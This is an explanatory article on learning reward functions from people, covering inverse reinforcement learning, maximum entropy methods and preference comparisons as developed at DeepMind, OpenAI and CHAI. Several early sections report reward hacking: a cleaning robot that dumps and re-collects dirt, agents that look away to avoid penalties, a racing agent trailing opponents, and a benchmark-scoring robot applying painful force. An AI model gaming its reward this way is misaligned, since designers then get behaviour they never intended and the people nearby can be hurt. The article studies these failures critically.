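# Learning the reward function from people: the aims and methods of DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI

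## Why learn the reward instead of fixing it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behavior to get higher numbers later. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and Dota, race simulated cars and, more recently, answer questions in plain language. The rule that produces the number is called the reward function. For most of the field's history, a person wrote that rule in code before training began. In reward learning, a system instead estimates the rule from people, for instance by watching them do the task or by asking them which of two attempts looks better. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed an early form of the problem in 1998. Much of the later work came from two companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, and from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

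### Agent, policy, reward and return

The program that acts is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a motor command. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run.

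The *reward function* gives a number to each situation and action along the way. Training aims at the *return*, which adds those numbers up over the whole trajectory:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $r$ the reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with $\gamma=1$ the return is a plain total. Because only the sum matters, a policy can do well by accepting low rewards now for higher ones later. People who write reward functions often forget this, and examples below show the results.

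Every training run also has settings that the designer chooses beforehand and that training does not change, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy. Engineers call these settings *hyperparameters*. A hand-written reward function is a hyperparameter in this sense, because every policy update uses it without changing it.

It is an odd hyperparameter, though. A designer can try five learning rates and keep whichever yields the highest return. Five reward functions do not allow that comparison, since each defines its own return, and a rule that handed out 1,000 points a step for anything at all would win. The designer needs some judgment from outside the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from researchers at Anthropic, its fellows program and the University of Edinburgh, writes the designer's problem as

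$$R^{*}\in\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

The learning procedure $\mathcal{A}_M$ trains a policy in environment $M$ using a candidate reward $R$ from the set $\mathcal{R}$, and $F$ then scores that policy by what the designer cares about. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto drew this distinction between reward and "fitness" in 2009. $F$ is a program in a benchmark, but elsewhere it is mostly somebody's opinion after seeing what the agent does.

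### A robot that makes its own dirt

Suppose a designer wants a clean floor and gives a robot 1 point for each piece of dirt it collects. The floor has 10 pieces of dirt, the run lasts 100 steps, and picking up or dumping a piece takes one step, ignoring travel time. A robot that collects all the dirt in the first 10 steps and then stops gets a return of 10. If it spends the remaining 90 steps dumping one piece and picking it up again, it earns another point every two steps, for a return of 10 + 45 = 55.

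Discounting does not help, because both robots earn the same in the first 10 steps and the dumping robot keeps earning afterwards, so its total is higher for any $\gamma$ above zero. The idea comes from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) retell it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a case of a seemingly reasonable reward with an absurd best policy.

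The learning algorithm worked correctly here. DeepMind (2020) attributes the fault in such cases to the task specification. The points for collected dirt are a *proxy reward*, which training uses in place of what the designer wants. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score from a proxy in a way the designer did not intend.

The obvious fix is to subtract a point for each piece dumped, which brings the net reward for a cycle to zero. But this penalty doesn't apply when the robot knocks soil out of a flowerpot, because it hasn't dumped anything. The designer could instead subtract a point for every dirty surface in view, but then the robot could avoid the penalty by looking away, a possibility that OpenAI raised when it described this class of problem. In Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the cleaning robot covers its messes with something it cannot see through.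 A reward function can only use the information it receives. The forum post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* makes the same point with a rule against lying, which in practice penalizes only the lies that someone catches.

Omissions from the reward also do damage. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) observes that agents are indifferent to whatever the reward leaves out, so the designer has to specify a very large number of things *not* to do. For example, a robot may still drive through a vase even if its rule about dirt has been perfectly patched.

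### What designers do in practice

A designer who saw the dumping robot would edit the rule and train again rather than ship it. Most hand-written rewards are developed this way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind published self-driving work how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had written down a weighted sum of features and then adjusted it by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory.

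*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes several well-known successes whose designers also revised the reward by hand. OpenAI's Dota team built its reward from many in-game signals. Experts on the game chose the weights at the start, and the team changed them a handful of times later. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. Sony's racing agent initially earned reward for progress around the track. It learned to stay behind an opponent that was fast enough, since it could keep earning reward there without risking a crash, so the engineers added a reward for overtaking.

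Both cases show why designers do not simply reward success. A reward that comes only at the end of a long task is *sparse*, and an agent that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. So designers add points for intermediate steps, such as the robot's point for each piece of dirt. This practice is called *shaping*. The added points speed up learning, but they can also change which policy is best.

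*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), is the most careful study of the habit. They surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error, and then ran two sets of experiments in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The true goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

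In their first experiments, which needed no designer, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true performance. They then changed the discount factor, a setting of the learning algorithm, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, agents spent on average between 5,000 and 20,000 steps not hungry over the whole of training at the higher discount factor, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at the lower one. A designer who tunes a reward by watching results is thus partly tuning it to the current algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting* and recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as "a form of hyperparameter" that helps the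 algorithm learn.

They then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Participants tried about four reward functions on average. All but one added shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn the task from the goal alone. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Most of these rewards failed only when the food and water were far apart, and 25 of the 30 were fine when they were close together.

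The transcripts suggest why. Most participants scored each state by how good it seemed, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though they seem to rank the states sensibly. The agent keeps receiving 0.3 while it drinks, and a trip to the food risks several steps at −1.

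The study used only one toy domain, and its "experts" were mostly PhD students, with seven undergraduates among them. Its other headline figure, that 68% of the participants it could test had overfitted, should also be read with caution. Booth and colleagues counted a participant if any reward they had tried and dropped did clearly better than the one they kept with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the participant was using a different one. The 16 wrong rewards are harder to dismiss, because the task required filling in only four numbers, which is about as easy as reward design gets.

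Language models now do much of this editing. In a run that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes, a model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated arm that had to press a button. The best produced a policy with 89% success and the worst 0%. The system kept the best, gave the model statistics from training, and asked for a revision. This kind of search often beats human reward writers on benchmark scores. Two members of the benchmark's team also watched the resulting behavior. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found the movement unnatural in all nine. A robot with a good score for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters from inside the project are not many, but the team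 also scripted a humanoid by hand to hop along facing backward, and it scored about as well. The loophole is therefore in the benchmark's reward, and a faster search guided by that reward does not close it.

### Who updates the reward, on what evidence, and when

Hand-written rewards already contain human feedback, because somebody watches a policy, dislikes what it does and changes a weight in the reward. Hand-written and learned rewards differ in who makes the change, what they base it on, and whether it can happen while the agent is still training.

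A designer who uses a fixed reward changes it only between runs, after watching fully or partly trained policies. If the robot discovers dumping at step one million of training, the rest of that run makes it better at dumping.

A reward can also be **learned once and then frozen**. A procedure fits the reward to a batch of demonstrations or judgments, and the policy then trains on the result. The people who supply the evidence don't need to write code or think about discounted sums, which is a significant advantage given the Hungry Thirsty results. While the policy trains, however, mistakes in a frozen reward go uncorrected, just as they do in a hand-written one. The evidence was also collected before the policy was trained, so it may not cover what the policy ends up doing. If the original batch has no examples of dumping dirt, the data don't show whether dumping is good or bad, and the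 reward learned for it is unpredictable.

The remaining case is a reward **learned alongside the policy**. People judge what the agent is doing now, the procedure refits the reward to all the judgments collected so far, and the policy trains on the latest version. If a robot started dumping, people would soon see this in the clips and mark it down, and the reward for dumping would fall in the same run. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system of this type in which people compare short video clips. The drawbacks are that people must stay available throughout and that the reward keeps changing as the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward.

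Even when the reward is learned, the designer must decide in advance how long the clips are, how often to assume that a person answers at random, and whom to ask. The designer now sets by hand the rule for interpreting people rather than the reward itself, and more data of the same kind won't correct a mistake in that rule.

Some proposals combine writing a reward with learning one. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, but agents later meet others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore has the machine treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer was thinking of. Booth and colleagues regard their own results as support for this approach, and the results do fit it. Most of the rewards worked where food and water were close together, and many of the same rewards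 failed where they were not.

### Reasons for learning a reward

The literature gives several reasons for going to this trouble. They are separable, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

Russell's original interest in learning reward functions was partly scientific, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Nobody can look up the reward function of a person or a bee, and writing one by hand is hard, so a method that inferred it from behavior would give a model of what the creature is after. The survey adds the engineering reason that a small change in the environment, such as a more slippery floor, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still describes the task and can be used to train a new policy.

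People also have goals that they can recognize but cannot write down. Christiano and colleagues give the example of scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is not clear what formula would pick out a well-scrambled egg, though almost anyone can recognize one on sight. Some of these goals are also hard to demonstrate, because the robot's body is nothing like a person's. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips from about an hour of human judgments, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. A person could in principle score every moment of training, but agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so it helps that a learned reward can stand in for the person most of the time.

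Even when a goal can be expressed, the task may not come with a score. Atari games display points and Dota has a winner. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) contrast these games with ordering food, answering email, software engineering and running a business, where there is no built-in score and the objective exists only in the user's intentions. Someone could be hired to write a reward for each such task, but Mathewson's complaint is that if every new goal takes significant human effort to turn into a reward signal, reinforcement learning will not get far outside environments that people built for it. This reason for learning the reward has weakened in places since 2018, because automatic checks such as unit tests can now supply the reward for a fair amount of programming and mathematics, but it still holds for answering email.

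Leike and colleagues want agents to do more than copy people, though imitation might seem a simpler answer to both difficulties. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game. A policy that copies people will not find such moves, but one that optimizes a reward might. It might also find a bug in the simulator, and a reward that tracks the user's intentions is supposed to favor the brilliant move over the exploit.

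The last reason is that a wrong reward can be dangerous. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people build a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they "had better be quite sure" of the purpose they put into it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues open their 2016 paper with the passage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, turned the worry into research problems. It describes two ways in which designers easily end up with a wrong objective: side effects that the objective leaves out, and reward hacking. It adds that checking what one really cares about may take too many resources to do often during training, and that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. On this view, a bad reward becomes more dangerous as the optimizer gets stronger. Writing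 a reward, watching the agent and rewriting the reward works for grid worlds, but it could fail when mistakes matter most, because designers see the behavior only after it has happened. Leike and colleagues agree that higher performance makes surprising behavior more likely, but add that a more competent agent may also be better at staying out of unsafe states.

Of these reasons, preventing danger is the hardest for reward learning to satisfy. A learned reward that is right most of the time is a large improvement for someone who has no score for their task, but it is not enough for someone worried about a powerful optimizer, because the optimizer will find the remaining errors.

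### DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI

In a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, proposed reward learning as a general route to *alignment*, meaning agents that act as their users intend, including on tasks too complex for people to evaluate unaided. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, ran the 2017 comparison experiments jointly with DeepMind and then applied the method to language models, where it became a standard part of training. CHAI, which Russell leads, wants machines that never treat the reward as settled. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the machine exists to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from human behavior.

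The three programs share people and ideas. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of the Berkeley framework in which the human can only state a preference between two clips.

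## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The oldest way to learn a reward from people is to watch them do the task. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain a recording of behavior, called a demonstration. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward and learning behavior from it.

### Why behavior is good evidence

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving to show why a reward function can be hard to write by hand. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often, and the reward function needs a weight for each. Both researchers could drive, but neither felt confident specifying the weights. However, people reveal these trade-offs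 when they drive. For example, someone who swerves onto the shoulder to avoid a car shows that they mind a collision more than leaving the road.

A simpler way to use the recording is *behavior cloning*, the basic form of imitation learning, which trains a policy to output the expert's action in each recorded situation and needs no reward. However, small errors take the agent into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes these compounding errors and a standard remedy called DAgger, which takes more of the expert's time because the expert must also supply the right action for situations that the agent itself has reached.

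Replaying an expert's exact path fails on a highway because the traffic is different every time. A reward that penalizes collisions still applies in new traffic, which is the main argument for inferring the reward rather than copying the actions.

Abbeel and Ng tested it on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a hidden reward. Their IRL method approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than three copying methods needed. The comparison somewhat favors IRL, because their method had an exact model of how actions move the agent around the grid, while the copying methods had only the demonstrations, and one of them acted at random wherever it had not seen the expert. But designers often do have a map or a simulator, and a reward lets them use it.

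### Ng and Russell's condition

Most IRL algorithms alternate between updating a guess at the reward and updating the policy to suit it, according to the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). This first requires knowing when a reward explains a piece of behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell answered this question in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) for the simplest case, in which there are finitely many states, and the effects of every action and the expert's choice in every state are known.

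Let $R$ be a list of the rewards of all the states. Let $P_{*}$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's action, and $P_a$ the same table for some other action $a$. The value $v$ of a state is the return from following the expert from there on. It equals the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) solves this relation for $v$:

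$$v = R+\gamma P_{*}v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v=(I-\gamma P_{*})^{-1}R$$

The expert's policy is optimal if and only if no other action ever leads, on average, to a better place:

$$(P_{*}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{*})^{-1}R\ \geq\ 0\quad\text{for every other action } a$$

The unknown $R$ enters these inequalities only linearly, so a computer can search the solutions quickly by linear programming.

Many reward functions satisfy the condition. Suppose a robot can be in a kitchen or a hall, and the expert always heads for the kitchen and stays there. The condition then reduces to $R_{\text{kitchen}}\geq R_{\text{hall}}$. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. An all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behavior.

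To choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, explains that they also capped the size of the rewards and added a penalty that pushes the reward of most states to zero. The margin favors rewards that make the expert's policy the unique optimum, and *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the inequalities hold strictly only in that case. The penalty reflects only a preference for simple answers, which nothing in the expert's behavior supports. Later proofs show that the ambiguity is not limited to toy cases.

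### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the right answer. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right lane or having just hit a car, so that $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the discounted total of each feature. If a policy has the same totals as the expert, it earns the same return *whatever the weights are*. If its totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its return is within $\epsilon$ too, provided the weights are no longer than 1 as a vector.

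The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Average the feature totals over the expert's demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert under the true reward. The designer can look through the policies and choose one, or mix them at random so that the average totals match the expert's. The number of demonstrations that guarantees this grows roughly as $k\log k$ for $k$ features and does not depend on the number of states.

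They then tried it in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad, and each time the algorithm found a policy that drove in recognizably the same style. In the "nice" style, the human spent 60% of the time in the right lane and never collided, and the learned policy also spent 60% there and almost never collided. In the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the learned reward gave collisions a strongly positive weight.

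Abbeel and Ng do not guarantee that the inferred weights are correct, and their fifth driving style is an example of the problem. The driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The learned policy did the same, but its weight on collisions was slightly positive, which describes someone who likes crashing rather than someone who doesn't care. This error is harmless for reproducing the style on the same road, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to use the reward elsewhere, which was the original reason for inferring one.

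### Maximum entropy

Feature matching leaves a loose end, because many different mixtures of behavior have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice by taking the probability distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the totals. Where actions have certain outcomes, it gives each trajectory $\zeta$ the probability

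$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f_\zeta$ contains the trajectory's feature totals, $\theta$ contains the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The expert no longer has to be perfect, because poor trajectories are improbable but still possible. An all-zero reward also no longer fits every set of demonstrations, since it implies that the expert acts at random.

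Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, which is the direction in which to move the weights, is simple:

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the expert's average feature totals $\tilde f$ minus the totals the model predicts. If real drivers make fewer hard left turns than the model predicts, the weight on hard left turns goes down. At the best fit the two sets of totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies here. There are too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm works backward from the end of the trip to compute the probability of each action, then forward to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

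### Two routes and a toll

Suppose a driver can take route A, which lasts 20 minutes and has one toll, or route B, which lasts 30 minutes and has none. The driver picks A 73% of the time. Let each minute cost $c$ units of reward and each toll cost $d$. Under the maximum entropy model, the difference in reward between the routes is the logarithm of the odds:

$$(-20c-d)-(-30c)=10c-d=\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 1$$

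This is one equation for two unknown weights. The table gives three solutions, along with what each predicts if route A acquires another toll.

| Cost of a minute, $c$ | Cost of a toll, $d$ | A toll is as bad as | Chance of taking A with two tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 minutes | 73% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 minutes | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 minutes | 5% |

All three fit the recorded choices equally well, and they disagree badly about the new situation.

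A fitting procedure will still return an answer. If it starts with both costs at zero, the model takes each route half the time and averages 25 minutes and 0.5 tolls, while the driver averages 22.7 minutes and 0.73 tolls. Because the driver spends fewer minutes and pays more tolls than the model, the gradient makes minutes costly and tolls slightly attractive. Plain gradient ascent ends near $c=0.1$ for minutes and $d=-0.01$ for tolls. The odd weight on collisions in Abbeel and Ng's simulator probably arose in a similar way, since the driver's crashes there were a side effect of staying in the middle lane.

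More trips on the same two roads won't help, but trips on different roads will. If the same driver also chooses between two free routes that differ by 5 minutes, and takes the quicker one 73% of the time, then $5c\approx1$, so $c=0.2$ and $d=1$. More generally, a learned reward carries over to new environments if the demonstrations come from environments that work in sufficiently different ways. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on this result in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because experts are expensive, their method chooses which environment to request demonstrations from next. In the example from *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward learned from driving on a test track may not be right for city streets.

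### Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the team described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded the short, circular and noisy ones. They then fitted the weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and kept 7,403 for testing.

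From only the start and end of a trip, the model predicted a most likely route that shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. The model matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, against 43% for the fastest-route rule. An earlier kind of IRL model, which assigns probabilities at each intersection rather than to whole routes, scored 77.7% and 51% on the same two measures.

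So the drivers cared about things other than time, and the method learned some of these preferences. However, most of the gain over the fastest-route rule came simply from learning weights, and comparatively little came from maximum entropy. The test trips had varied destinations, which is some test of transfer, but they were all in the same city as the training trips.

### Adversarial versions and a robot arm

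The taxi model needed a road map and a hand-picked list of features. Adversarial methods replace the list with a neural network and learn from the agent's own attempts instead of a map. One network, the reward, trains to score the expert's behavior above the agent's, while the policy trains to raise its own score:

$$\max_r\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r]-\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\Big)$$

This is close to Abbeel and Ng's loop, but it makes many small updates instead of fully training a policy in each round. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) classes such methods as distribution matching, because they aim to make the agent's behavior statistically indistinguishable from the expert's. If they succeed, a reward trained only on the agent's latest behavior can no longer distinguish it from the expert's and settles to a constant. Training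 the two networks against each other is also unstable, and earlier versions often needed thousands of attempts, which is impractical on a physical robot.

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, got inverse reinforcement learning from observation to work on real robot arms at the University of Washington. Their system is given recordings of the task but not the motor commands. It learns to predict the results of its own actions, uses these predictions to plan ahead, and draws on everything it has tried so far to compare new behavior with the recordings. After less than 40 minutes of training, it picked up and placed an object with 82% success. Behavior cloning, which was also given the motor commands, reached 12%, and a reinforcement learning method that had both demonstrations and a hand-written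 reward never succeeded.

The 82% is for the best saved version of the policy, which the team selected afterwards by testing. The version at the end of training managed 68%, still far ahead. On an easier block-pushing task, the system's best version scored 100% and its last 62%, against 94% for cloning, so which method did better depends on the version counted. Cloning is hard to beat when the recordings already cover the situations that come up. The reward here is mainly a means of getting the robot to imitate well, and the results don't show that it could serve as a statement of the goal for use in other settings.

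### Needing someone who can do the task

Every method above requires a person who can do the task, or at least steer the robot through it, so there are no demonstrations to learn from when nobody can do either. Zhu and colleagues point out that demonstrations are hard to get when a robot is awkward to operate or skilled people are scarce.

An agent that learns from demonstrations also tends to do no better than the demonstrator, because feature matching and adversarial training both aim to reproduce the expert's behavior. Optimizing the inferred reward could in principle do better. In the route example, a policy that imitates the driver takes A 73% of the time, while one that optimizes the fitted reward always takes A. Always taking A is an improvement if the trips on B were lapses, but a mistake if the driver was dropping a child at a school on route B and the features don't include schools.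 The recordings look the same in both cases. People's judgments of the agent's own attempts provide evidence that demonstrations lack, which is why later experiments on Atari games combined the two.

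## Fitting a reward to human comparisons

In the 2017 method from OpenAI and DeepMind, a person compares pairs of short clips, and the system fits a reward function to a few hundred or a few thousand of these comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues write that they follow the same basic approach as Riad Akrour's group, whose papers of 2012 and 2014 had people compare whole trajectories in small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano's team took the idea of asking about short clips from Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012), who tested it only on simulated answers. TAMER, a system that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, also fitted a reward to human feedback, in much simpler tasks. The contribution of Christiano's team in 2017 was to scale up this kind of learning, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward. Most of their answers came from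 contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Because the clips were short, the team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time.

### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
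2. The system picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories, each clip 1 to 2 seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person chooses one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell."
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, and the policy starts using the new version.

The processes run asynchronously. A contractor needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare a typical pair of clips, and the simulator could simulate many more steps in that time. In the Atari experiments, contractors compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips. These clips contain 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million in a run, and the reward model scores the rest.

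The timing of the questions also matters. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, which gave the reward model initial data. After that, the rate of questions fell steadily but never reached zero. When the team collected all the answers at the beginning, the agents did badly, for reasons a later section explains.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to each step, but the person only says which clip is better. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over a clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

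$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

This is the maximum entropy formula for demonstrations, applied to a choice between only two trajectories. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means minimizing

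$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big(\mu(1)\ln\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\ln\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ records the answer, with 1 on the preferred clip and 0 on the other, or ½ on each for a tie. The system throws away pairs that the person couldn't compare.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 for one clip and 0.2 for the other. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. If the person does, the loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx0.31$, and training slightly widens the gap between the two totals. If the person picks the other clip, the loss is about 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large.

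People sometimes press the wrong key, however large the difference between the clips, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the follow-up from the same two companies, gives the correction as $0.9\hat P+0.05$, which turns the 73% into 71%. The correction makes more difference when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10, the plain formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and a loss of 10. With the correction, the probability never falls below 5% and the loss never exceeds 3, so one mistaken answer cannot change the reward model very much.

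Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes none of the predictions, because both clips have the same length. The team therefore shifted and rescaled the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on it. The size of a difference in reward is also hard to learn from comparisons. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a person gives the same answer when comparing clips worth 10 and 11 as when comparing clips worth 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference between these cases only if its training data happens to include other pairs with rewards in between.

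The answers also don't show which moment in a clip led to the preference. The reward model must infer this from many overlapping examples, and the policy then trains on its step-by-step estimates. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch between whole-clip comparisons and per-step rewards seriously harms learning, and update the policy on whole segments instead.

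Another assumption is that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most work still makes this assumption, although Knox and others challenged it in 2022. Two clips of a robot can contain equal rewards but end in very different positions, and a person may well prefer the one that ends with the robot on its feet. Christiano and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling contractors to decide based only on events they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the agent got into that situation.

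### Choosing which clips to show

A reward model learns little from most pairs of clips. To find the useful pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The policy's reward was the average of the three models' rescaled outputs.

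For instance, if the three models give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the pair is a good candidate. If all three give it 50%, the pair is not, even though each prediction is uncertain. All three rate the clips as about equally good, so the person's answer would probably be random.

Christiano and colleagues called this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain over random choice on Atari games and dropped the ensemble, which had also slowed updates to the reward model.

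Later methods estimate how much an answer would reveal about the reward, as the 2017 team had wanted to do. This is practical when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, because the system can keep a probability distribution over the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines the idea with demonstrations. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and keeps it well away from a laptop but gives little thought to its distance from people. A standard method starts from what the demonstrations imply about both distances, and wastes early questions correcting what it wrongly inferred about the distance from people. Merker and colleagues discard what the demonstrations imply about the neglected feature, so that the questions concentrate on it.

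In simulation, this improved the recovered reward by an average of 13% after five questions. In a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task, telling them which feature the robot was unsure about also helped. However, the study supplied the correct list of neglected features, which a real system would have to infer. In the simulations, wrong guesses made the recovered reward worse, at least until there were enough answers.

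### Simulated robots, Atari games and a backflip

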